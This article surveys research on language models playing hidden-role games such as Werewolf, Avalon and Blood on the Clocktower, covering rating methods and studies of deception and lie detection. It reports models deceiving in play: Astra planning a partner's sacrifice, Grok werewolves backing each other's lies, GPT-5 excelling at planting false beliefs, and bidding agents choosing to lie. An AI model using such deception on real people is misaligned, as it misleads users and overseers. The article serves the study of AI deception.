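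Every player also has a role with a special power. The Investigator, a good role, learns who the evil players might be, and the Undertaker learns the role of whoever was executed that day. Some of this information is wrong because an evil player interfered with it or because the rules build in errors. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, a guide to a separate tournament in the same game, gives the example of the Fortune Teller, who picks two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon. One other player, the "red herring", also registers as a Demon throughout the game.

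Patel ranked the models on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first. It finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

### What 430 Elo points means

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. It converts the gap between two ratings into the share of games that player A should win against player B:

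$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and each player should win half the time. Astra's lead makes the exponent −430/400, or −1.075. Ten to that power is about 0.084, so Astra should win 1/1.084, or about 92%, of its games against Opus 4.6.

The ratings themselves come from results. In the simplest version, a player's rating changes after each game by

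$$\Delta R_A = K(S_A - E_A)$$

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how fast ratings move. With a *K* of 20, Astra would gain 1.6 points for beating Opus 4.6 and lose 18.4 for losing to it. Ratings stop drifting when players win about as often as the formula predicts. Some tournaments instead use the closely related Bradley–Terry method, which fits all the ratings to all the results at once.

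The 92% is therefore a prediction based on ratings, and Astra's actual share of wins against Opus 4.6 may differ. It also doesn't measure absolute skill. Patel's tournament included only models, so we can't tell from the ratings how Astra would do against experienced human players.

Ratings can also depend on how a tournament presents the game to the models. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, reports that Astra finished 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March. That puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6. Clocktower Radio, which has run 1,560 games, ranks them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 at 1681 ± 53 and Opus 4.6 at 1617 ± 70. These margins overlap, so GPT-5.4 may not be better there. But if the errors are independent, the 95% range for its lead is about −24 to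 152 points, and a deficit of 150 is well outside that range.

Clocktower Radio gave GPT-5.4 a low reasoning setting, which makes its higher position more surprising. The software around the models may explain some of the disagreement. Clocktower Radio makes models compress the game's history into a short, fixed-size memory to imitate human forgetting. It also makes them write out several possible versions of who is who before they act. Its developers report that this second requirement significantly improved performance across models, even those that already reasoned at length. A model's rating therefore partly reflects how much the software helps it organise its reasoning.

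### A sacrifice that depended on what others would infer

In one of Patel's games, copies of Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, falsely claimed to be the Investigator. One of his minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power works even if he is dead. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. Alex called himself "expendable" and pointed out that if the good team had an Undertaker, the Undertaker would see that Alex was the Baron, which would strengthen Harper's story.

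Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex. The Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

Alex had predicted what another player would learn, what that player would conclude from it, and how that conclusion would affect the group's view of Harper. The message is better evidence of this second-order reasoning than an explanation given afterwards, because Alex wrote it before any of these events happened.

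The good players' mistake was to treat a correct accusation as proof of an honest accuser. Suppose they first thought Harper equally likely to be honest or evil, and that an honest Investigator's accusation would be right half the time. If an evil player would never accuse a partner, the Undertaker's discovery proves that Harper is honest. If an evil player would do so one time in five, the probability that he is honest is

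$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 0.71$$

If an evil player would do it half the time, the discovery is not evidence. The facts about Alex are the same in each case, but the good players' conclusion depends on whether they consider that somebody might want his own partner executed.

Patel picked this game because it was striking, so it shows that Astra can plan such a sacrifice but not that it often does. He also found that current models have limited ability to plan and reason over a long game. Blanco reports that Anthropic's models were easier to fool than OpenAI's because they were less sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models were nearly equal when playing evil, which suggests that OpenAI's advantage in the ranking came mainly from being harder to deceive.

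### Two Werewolf tournaments

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, added Werewolf to their Game Arena in February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes the game as a test of probabilistic reasoning, communication and collaboration. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), Oran Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also presents it as safety research. He writes that playing villagers tests whether a model can detect manipulation, while playing werewolves tests its ability to deceive in a setting where deception does no harm.

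In the table of 22 January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. The table predates Opus 4.6 and Astra, so it can't be compared with Patel's. As an example of what the two models did well, Kelly says they noticed that a player's votes didn't match his public claims. This skill is useful, but a model can find such a contradiction by comparing the votes with the claims, without working out what the player wanted.

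Game Arena ranks Werewolf players by an "equilibrium rating" instead of Elo. Kelly doesn't say how it works, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method with the same name that addresses a weakness of Elo. Suppose model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No single list of ratings can describe this cycle, and adding four near-copies of B to the tournament would raise A's Elo even though A had not improved. The proposed rating is "clone-invariant", which means such copies don't change it.

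Patterns like this do seem to occur in Werewolf. Foaster, an AI company, ran a round-robin in 2025 in which each pair of models played 10 matches. In one game, two werewolves played by xAI's Grok 4 backed each other's story against the real seer, and the remaining villager, played by OpenAI's GPT-OSS, believed them. In another, villagers played by Alibaba's Qwen3 noticed two copies of Grok 4 defending each other in unison. The villagers voted one out, and the witch poisoned the other that night.

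Foaster's games have two werewolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch. The witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and one that kills. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor who breaks tied votes, which gives them some behaviour to discuss on the first day. Each day's discussion has three rounds, and players who want to speak must first declare whether they will attack, defend or analyse. The software records players' private thoughts alongside their speeches, and in some games their voting intentions before and after each message.

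Most usefully, every model gets one Elo rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. Foaster interprets the first as skill at manipulation and the second as resistance to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 was clearly the strongest overall. Grok 4 Fast had a werewolf rating of 1242, compared with 1168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 1134 for Grok 4. Grok 4 Fast usually kept quiet and exploited the villagers' mistakes, while the other two tried to dominate the discussion.

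The 34-point gap between Kimi K2 and Grok 4 is too small to mean much. If Grok 4 won half its games as the werewolves against some group of villagers, a model rated 34 points higher would win 55% against the same group. Each of the seven models in the first round-robin played only about 30 games as the werewolves, so a model that won half of them would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

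The recorded games show more about what the models understood. Kimi K2, playing a werewolf named Hugo, asked in public why the werewolves had chosen to attack Alice. Nobody had died that night, so only the werewolves and the witch could know who the target was. Alice noticed the slip at once. Hugo then claimed to be the witch, having reasoned privately that the real witch might not contradict him for fear of exposing herself. Many players accepted his claim until the real witch used her killing potion to end the deception.

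Hugo had lost track of what the villagers knew, which is the kind of mistake false-belief stories test for, and then made a clever prediction about the witch. A win or a loss can't show both the mistake and the prediction. Alice caught him by asking how he could know something, without needing to identify his plan.

### What else goes into a win

One side usually has an advantage in these games. Good teams won 931 of Clocktower Radio's 1,560 games, or 60%. Between otherwise equal teams, that advantage would equal about 70 Elo points, enough to distort a ranking if some models played the good side more often. Clocktower Radio avoids this by playing every game twice with the teams swapped.

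Swapping makes the overall rating fair, but the rating still combines two different abilities. The table gives some of Clocktower Radio's results.

| Model | Rating | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

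The ratings of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 are too close to separate, but MiMo won far more often on the good side and Kimi won more often on the evil side. Someone choosing a model to spot deception would want to know its win rate on the good side and would learn little from its rating. DeepSeek V3.2 very rarely won on the good side but won more than a third of its games on the evil side.

Even a high win rate on the good side may not come from understanding other players' intentions. Clocktower provides so many clues about roles that much of the game is a logic puzzle, and Clocktower Radio's developers pushed models to treat it as one. A model can find the Demon by checking every possible arrangement of roles against the clues, with little thought about anyone's motives. Werewolf has fewer such clues, but models can use players' habits of speech instead. In Mittal's games with the Jester,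 who makes those habits misleading, the Jester won 60 to 70% of the time and the werewolves never won more than 20%.

A single event can also decide a game. In Clocktower, evil wins immediately if the players execute the Saint, one of the good roles. This happened 71 times in Clocktower Radio's games, which would account for about one in nine of evil's wins. Some of these executions probably resulted from skilful manipulation and others from poor play by the good team, but each counts as one win for evil.

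Filling a team with copies of one model prevents weak teammates from lowering a strong model's results. However, copies may also understand each other unusually well, as the GRAIL players did in Avalon. On the evil side, their similarity can be a disadvantage, as it was for Grok 4's werewolves. Such a tournament therefore measures how well a model works with itself, and the model might do noticeably better or worse in a mixed group.

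In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had models play a game resembling Among Us, in which one impostor and five crewmates move between rooms and carry out tasks. The crewmates can win by voting out the impostor, but they can also win without identifying anyone, by finishing their tasks or having someone survive until time runs out.

Yuan and colleagues therefore check what the players say. GPT-5.5 breaks each speech into separate claims, such as "I saw Alice in the storage room", and a program compares them with a complete record of who was where at each moment. Across 270 games between three leading models that can process images, even the best model got 15.1% of its checkable claims about location wrong. Of the players' accusations, 45.0% were based on something the accuser had seen and 43.4% on what others had said in the same meeting. The remaining 11.5% had neither kind of support,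 and win rates don't distinguish those that happened to identify the impostor from careful deductions.

### Comparing models with strong human players

Researchers can also judge each decision separately instead of looking only at who won. *Beyond Survival* takes this approach, using more than 80 games of Werewolf from *Panda Kill*, a televised series with 48 human players and 15 variants of the rules. After every game, an expert host explains the players' bluffs and motives. Annotators transcribed the speeches, reconstructed the votes and night actions, and marked the decisive moments involving the most valuable player (MVP).

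In the first part of the test, the model sees a game stopped at one of these moments and chooses what the MVP should do from nine options, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The right answer paraphrases what the MVP actually did. Some of the wrong answers would be right if the facts were slightly different, for example if another player had a different role. Others follow from a common error, such as trusting a player because they have been friendly. The questions cover role inference, strategic judgement, persuasion, reasoning about deception and weighing up alternative actions.

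In the second part, a model's vote counts as correct if it matches the vote of the winning side's MVP, and the players it names as opponents must match the true roles. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the 15 models.

| Model | All nine-option questions | Questions about deception | Same vote as the MVP | Naming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 69.5 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
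| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 | 53.9 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 52.5 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2 | 50.2 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.8 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 49.6 |

Models were much better at choosing persuasive statements than at reasoning about deception. GPT-5 scored 79.5% on persuasion, 27 points above its score on deception. A tournament would combine these abilities, so a model could make up for poor judgement of other players by being convincing.

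A model could vote well without being good at identifying its opponents. DeepSeek-R1 matched the MVP's vote slightly more often than GPT-5 did but was 18 points worse at naming opponents. It may have followed the direction of the discussion, which often led to the right person in these games because the MVP's side went on to win.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead on the nine-option questions is suspect because the researchers used that model to generate the questions and the wrong answers. In the second part, where the right answers are human votes and true roles, it came second at voting and fifth at naming opponents.

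The voting scores also seem to come from few votes. All 15 scores match multiples of 1/165 after rounding, which is what 33 votes answered five times each would produce. With 33 votes, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to the choice of games. The prompts also contained only public information, so if the MVP was a seer who had privately identified a werewolf, the model had to match the vote without the evidence behind it.

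*Beyond Survival* also tests two other abilities that help a player win, knowing the rules and resisting persuasion. Adding a short reminder of the rules raised GPT-5 nano's score on the nine-option questions only from 31.7% to 33.5%, and GPT-5's from 60.3% to 60.9%, so forgotten rules explain few of the errors. When the researchers replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, decision scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 rose by nearly 7% in relative terms, and GPT-5's by about 1%. The researchers suspect that some models treat another player's persuasive speech as an instruction to follow. With the summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 also did about 5% worse on the nine-option questions, perhaps because the summaries removed clues to what the speakers were trying to achieve.

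## Why reading intentions may or may not reveal deception

Researchers often present tests of intention reading as a step towards catching deceivers. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Someone who deceives you intends you to believe something he thinks is false.
2. To recognise what he did as deception, you have to attribute that intention to him.
3. If you are better at reading intentions in general, you will be better at reading this one.
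4. So a better reader of intentions is a better detector of deception.

A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) cites Isaac and Bridewell's view that a machine needs to infer others' mental states both to deceive and to detect deception. In *AVCORP*, a collection of annotated Avalon games, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that a detector has to work out what a player wants it to believe, and why, as well as what the player believes.

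### How a listener can reason about a lie

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, turned this idea into a model and tested it on people. A sender sees the true state of the world, *k*, and reports *k\**, which may be different. A receiver then accepts the report or challenges it. The value she expects from a challenge is proportional to

$$\sum_k U_R(\text{challenge};k^*,k)\;P_S(k^*\mid k)\;P(k)$$

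Here *P(k)* is how common each state is, *P<sub>S</sub>* is how likely she thinks the sender is to report *k\** when the truth is *k*, and *U<sub>R</sub>* is what she gains or loses by challenging. To estimate *P<sub>S</sub>*, she has to think about the sender's mind.

Suppose Jack rolls a die in secret, and Ruth has to pay him the number he reports unless she catches him lying. She thinks half of all players are honest and the rest always claim a six. If she is right, sixes make up 7/12 of all reports and false sixes 5/12, so a reported six has a 5/7 chance (71%) of being a lie. She has no reason to doubt a five. If Jack foresees this, he will claim a five, and if Ruth foresees that, she will distrust fives too.

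Oey and colleagues found that receivers took the sender's goals into account when deciding which reports to challenge. Senders adjusted their lies to what the receiver would find plausible, even when they knew the receiver had mistaken beliefs about the world. The second finding is the stronger evidence of reasoning about another mind, but it concerns how senders design lies rather than how receivers detect them.

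### An arms race in theory of mind

In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Stefan Sarkadi simulated how this contest develops in a whole population. Some agents deceive and others investigate, and they differ in how many levels deep they can reason about other minds. To dominate the deceivers, investigators had to reason one level deeper than them. Song, Sarkadi and Han point out in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) that theory of mind helps agents outreason deceivers but also pressures deceivers to reason more deeply.

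In Avalon, Jack might falsely tell Ruth that Paul is good. The lie works if she simply believes him, but if she wonders why he wants her to, she may start to suspect both him and Paul. Once Jack knows that she distrusts him, he can truthfully tell her that Tom is good and expect her to conclude that Tom is his partner. *Sophisticated Deception in Junior Middle School Students* calls this double bluffing, telling the truth to somebody who won't believe it. To see through it, Ruth has to realise that Jack is counting on her distrust.

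If Sarkadi's model is right, a detector's success depends on how deeply it reasons compared with the deceiver. A high score on a test of reading intentions would not be enough against a deceiver who reasons one level deeper.

Deeper reasoning also has limits. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) cites earlier research in which agents using first- and second-order reasoning beat shallower opponents, but further levels added little. In the simulations in *Between prudence and paranoia*, agents with overly sophisticated theory of mind became paranoid and lost trust and rewards. An agent that can imagine a hidden motive behind any remark may accuse too many honest players.

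Even a shallow reasoner can respond defensively to a deeper one whose intentions it can't work out, as *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) showed with simulated agents. In one of the paper's games, a sender repeatedly offers to split some money with a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. In models of this kind, agents can represent only minds shallower than their own, so a receiver can't work out what a deeper sender intends. But it can still detect that the offers don't fit any sender it can model. It then stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy, which may deter the sender.

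This mechanism reduced exploitation, which contradicts the claim that detecting deception requires attributing the right intention. However, it detects unexpected behaviour, so an honest partner with odd habits might also trigger it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that such a mechanism can become too sensitive.

Song and colleagues are less optimistic. They conclude that defending against deeper reasoners works only when agents care solely about their own payoffs, and that deceivers willing to take losses to harm you probably can't be deterred. Avalon looks like a hard case because one side can win only if the other loses. But Alon and colleagues' mechanism also helped in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss, so the limit may be less strict than Song and colleagues suggest.

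### Five cases from the games

Jack's true remark that his quest succeeded is an example of what Saad and colleagues call truthful misdirection. Ruth can catch him only by recognising that he wants her to think he is good. But if Tom had gone on the quest, he could have made the same remark for the same reason, and the only difference would be that she was right to think so. Ruth therefore needs some evidence about Jack's role before she can recognise his remark as deceptive, whereas the argument depends on her reading his intention first.

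An honest mistake fits the argument better. If Tom misremembers a vote and wrongly says that Ruth approved a team, he hasn't deceived anyone. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes the same point about politicians who believe their own false claims. Researchers can sometimes tell errors from lies by reading an agent's private reasoning. *Evolving Deception* (2026) did this with model agents that competed by making bids. In one condition, agents using Google's Gemini explicitly chose to lie in 80% of turns, and agents using Alibaba's Qwen did so in 60%. Tom's fellow players can't read his thoughts, so they have to judge whether he had anything to gain.

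Nora, as Merlin, hides what she knows to help the good side. Suppose Ruth could tell perfectly who was hiding knowledge, but not what they knew. She would pick out Nora, Jack and Paul, and her chance of naming the evil pair would rise only from one in six to one in three. To do better, she would have to read each player's intentions and notice that Nora wants the quests to succeed. She would also have to keep what she had learned about Nora to herself, because the Assassin is looking for Merlin.

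Players can catch some lies without considering the liar's aims. If Jack claims to have rejected a team that he approved, the voting record contradicts him. In Foaster's tournament, the werewolf Hugo made a subtler mistake by asking about an attack that an ordinary villager couldn't have known about. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) uses the term semantic leakage for accidentally revealing information that an honest speaker could not have. Neither slip proves an intention to deceive. Jack, for example, may have forgotten how he voted. But when the rules give some players a reason to lie, a slip like this is often enough to justify voting against the player who made it.

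A listener can also name a player's aim correctly in an intention-guessing test and still fall for the player's lie. Suppose Paul, in a game of Werewolf, falsely says that he is the seer and has discovered that Tom is a werewolf. Everyone can see that he wants the village to vote Tom out, but a real seer who had found a werewolf would want the same. An honest player and a liar can share an immediate aim and differ only in what they believe.

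### Truth-default theory

Truth-default theory, which Levine (2014) introduced, offers a different account of how people catch lies. In this account, people presume that others are basically honest and often don't consider deception until something makes them suspicious. This is usually sensible, because most communication is honest.

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Park and Levine's probability model uses such figures to predict overall accuracy when a share *t* of the statements is true:

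$$\text{accuracy} = 0.61\,t + 0.47\,(1-t)$$

With equal numbers of truths and lies, this gives 54%. If 90% of the statements are true, accuracy rises to about 60%, although nobody has become better at spotting lies. Someone who believed everything would score 90%. A language model's accuracy is equally hard to interpret without knowing what share of the statements were lies.

The people in these studies knew they had to judge honesty. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. Making people suspicious doesn't raise their overall accuracy, because they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths.

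Levine attributes the low accuracy partly to people judging others by their manner, since some liars seem sincere and some honest people seem evasive. *Lie Detection*, a review of detection methods, also concludes that people can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues. Levine writes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that most lies in everyday life come out later, through a confession or contradicting evidence. This finding relies on people's memories of how they discovered lies, and they may have forgotten an odd look or pause that first made them suspicious.

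*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) advises interviewers to ignore people's demeanor and listen to what they say. It recommends that they investigate before the interview, ask questions whose answers they can check, and judge how plausible the answers are in context. A player who compares other players' claims with their votes does something similar.

The theory still leaves a role for mind reading. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine writes that people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive, so a detector benefits from knowing who has such a reason. That requires some understanding of what people want, but a detector can often infer this from the situation. For example, you can know that a salesman earns a commission without studying his words. In Avalon, the rules reveal the evil side's motives but not who is on that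 side.

Players in hidden-role games also know from the start that somebody is deceiving them, so these games can't test whether a model would become suspicious on its own. Wagner and colleagues treat becoming suspicious as a separate step from drawing the right inference.

Other researchers dispute the idea of a default. Street argues that people make informed judgements and adapt them to the situation because reliable signs of lying are scarce. Both accounts explain why people are bad at detecting lies when they have only a speaker's manner to go on.

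### Interpersonal deception theory

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory focuses on how the deceiver and the listener react and adapt to each other (EBSCO, *Interpersonal deception theory*). If Ruth looks doubtful, Jack can change his story or his tone. But keeping up a deception is demanding, and she may notice the strain in his behaviour.

Burgoon, Buller and colleagues tested the theory in *Interpersonal Deception* with interviews between friends and between strangers. Some interviewees lied, and the researchers made some interviewers suspicious. Participants perceived deceit and suspicion when these were present. This is compatible with Bond and DePaulo's 54% accuracy, because liars can seem slightly less honest on average while most lies still succeed.

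Levine and his colleagues claimed that the probability model better explained the results of live conversations. Burgoon (2015) replied in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. She also argued that their test rested on a misunderstanding of what makes deception interactive, and that people's judgements change as the messages become more or less deceptive. Her first objection is fair, because the formula takes the 61% and 47% as given. However, the formula also predicts that those two figures stay the same when the share of lies changes, which can be tested.

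The dispute is relevant to tests in which a model reads a finished transcript, because the model can't question anyone and the deceiver can't react to its doubts. But asking questions doesn't always improve detection. Levine reports that well-chosen questions make people more accurate, but merely hearing someone answer questions makes people more likely to believe them without improving their accuracy.

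### The same skill helps a deceiver

Understanding what others believe also helps with deceiving them. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*, report that people who lied better in a laboratory game also detected lies better. The shared ability seemed unrelated to IQ or emotional intelligence, so it may not be general social skill. Top and colleagues cite experiments in which children who lied better also did better on theory-of-mind stories.

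Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models could create beliefs in others as well as recognise them. The model received a goal instead of a question about where Sally will look for her marble. For example, it had to make one character believe that an object was in a particular room when it wasn't, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without telling them anything. Some goals were second-order, such as giving one character a false belief about what another believed.

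The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs arose. To pass, a model had to achieve every part of the goal or answer every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each of four models passed, out of the six tested.

| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
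| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the four models at answering questions and by far the highest at creating false beliefs. It succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have badly underestimated its ability to mislead. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its success varied more from one setting to another.

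The characters in these tasks always obeyed the model and never became suspicious, so deceiving them was much easier than deceiving a wary opponent. The models were also following instructions, so the results don't show whether they would choose to deceive. Both people and models found true beliefs easier to create than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for alignment. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, so it may shrink further as models improve.

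## Picking out the deceivers from game records

A model that can mislead others may still fail to notice when somebody misleads it. The most direct test is to give it the record of a game and ask who the deceivers were. Some researchers instead show it one message at a time and ask whether that message is deceptive.

Whether a player is evil and whether a message is deceptive are separate questions, since Merlin, a good player, also deceives and evil players often tell the truth. The amount of evidence can differ too, because a player's votes, quests and talk provide evidence throughout a game, while a single message may provide almost none.

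### Role inference in human games

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) introduced Avalon-NLU, a set of 20 six-player games played by people over text chat. The good side had Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants, and the evil side had Morgana and the Assassin. The games lasted 72 minutes on average and produced 2,384 messages in total. Evil won 13 games, nine of them because the Assassin correctly identified Merlin.

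In the test, a model read a game as an outside observer and labelled each player good, evil or Merlin. Stepputtis and colleagues tested models on six of the games and had three people read each one for comparison. The table gives F1 scores for models that saw the whole game. "Record" means the proposed teams, the votes and the quest results.

| Reader | Good players | Evil players | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
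| GPT-4, chat only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, record only | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, both | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, both | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B, both | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 was no better than a random guesser at finding evil players when it had only the game record. Nearly all of its success came from the conversation, although a careful reader can learn a good deal from votes and failed quests. People were much better at finding evil players. The Merlin column is very weak evidence because the six games contain only six Merlins, along with 12 evil players.

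The games also suggest that lying can help players gather information. Evil players who lied more often were more likely to identify Merlin, and Stepputtis and colleagues suspect that Merlin gives himself away by trying to counter the lies. They report several such correlations from just 20 games, so this one may be a coincidence.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the games because the players were real people trying to win.

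### Judging one message at a time

*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) used the same 20 games to test whether a model can recognise deceptive messages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, labelled each message true or deceptive, first from the message alone and then with all the earlier messages in the game.

Giving Gemini the earlier messages barely improved its ability to tell true messages from deceptive ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on true and deceptive messages, rose from 52.0% to 52.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, but 82% of the messages were true, so a program that called every message true would have scored 82%.

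The published figures imply that without the history, Gemini flagged about 74% of the deceptive messages and about 70% of the true ones. With the history, it flagged about 26% of the deceptive messages and about 21% of the true ones. The history made Gemini less likely to flag messages of either kind, but didn't help it tell them apart.

The models' low scores may be partly due to the labels used to grade them. Clay and colleagues chose Avalon because good players also have reasons to lie, but Stepputtis and colleagues say their deception labels cover only evil players' messages. If so, Merlin's pretence of ignorance counts as true, and a model that recognised it as deception would be marked wrong. Clay and colleagues also had difficulty labelling the messages.

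### Speakers' labels and listeners' judgments

Another way to get an answer key is to ask the speaker. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, did this in 100 games of Werewolf between language models. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, which of four types it was:

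- omission, or leaving out something relevant
- distortion, or presenting true facts in a misleading way
- misdirection, or drawing attention away from what matters
- fabrication, or making something up

The other players judged the same statement without seeing the speaker's label and rated their suspicion from 0 to 1. The program combined each new rating *s* with the listener's earlier suspicion *D* of that speaker:

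$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}}$$

If a listener had rated someone 0.2 and then rated a new statement 0.9, the person's rating would rise to 0.69, so one suspicious remark outweighs a long record of honesty.

The design measures deceiving separately from detecting deception, which a win rate can't do. But the published numbers conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolves' turns. The detailed results cover 324 statements, which would be about ten games' worth at the reported average of 32 per game, and classify 69.4% of them as deceptive, counting all roles together. Agarwal and colleagues also report an overall detection accuracy of 52%, but their table of right and wrong judgments gives 57%.

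That table is still the best guide to how well the listeners did. They flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest. Since 72% of the judgments were of statements labelled deceptive, someone who called every statement deceptive would have been right more often than the listeners. That person would also have had a precision of 72%, about the same as the reported 71 to 73%.

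Listeners may have been poor judges, but the speakers' labels are also strange. Villagers have little to hide, yet they called 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. If deception means intentionally causing a false belief, most hedging wouldn't count. So part of the gap between speakers and listeners probably comes from disagreement about what "deceptive" means.

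These labels also show that even a perfect detector of deceptive statements might do little to help find the werewolves. Two of the eight players are werewolves, so a random speaker has a 25% chance of being one. Knowing that the speaker's latest statement was labeled deceptive would raise that chance to only about 26%, because the other players used the label almost as often.

In Agarwal and colleagues' table, listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and only 40.1% of fabrications. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that overt lies attract attention while omissions go unnoticed. A model that invents a clear, confident story may sound more honest than one that hedges.

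Listeners seemed to judge players better over time. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed around 45%. That would fit the idea that weak clues add up over a game. But in another table, average suspicion of the doctor is 60.8%, higher than the werewolves' 53.3%, so the trend needs confirmation.

The study's guiding hypothesis is that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, which is consistent with models being good at deceiving but poor at detecting it. But the rate of self-reported deception measures how often players tried to deceive, not how well they did it. Testing the hypothesis would also require comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

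### Labels from what the speaker knew

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, avoided self-reports by working out what each speaker knew. They used videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf and recorded what every player had done and seen during the night. A statement counts as true if it follows from what the speaker knew, false if it contradicts what the speaker knew, and neutral otherwise, as with questions, guesses and opinions. An honest mistake doesn't count as a lie, because it doesn't contradict what the speaker knew.

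GPT-4o classified 74.0% of the statements correctly in games between novices, but mostly by recognising neutral ones. Of the statements that were true or false, it classified 27.6% correctly and usually mistook the rest for neutral. None of the 12 models could reliably distinguish truths from lies.

Unlike the Avalon study by Clay and colleagues, this one found that the conversation helped. Without the earlier dialogue, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on true and false statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. Kang and colleagues also gave models a running memory of what each player knew, had heard and had done, which raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy to 41.7% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 33.9% to 36.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 127 true or false statements, so each gain from the memory is probably three statements.

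Labels of this kind identify lies but miss deception that uses true statements. If Jack says truthfully that his quest succeeded, the statement is labeled true even if he wants Ruth to draw a false conclusion from it.

### A corpus of scripted Avalon games

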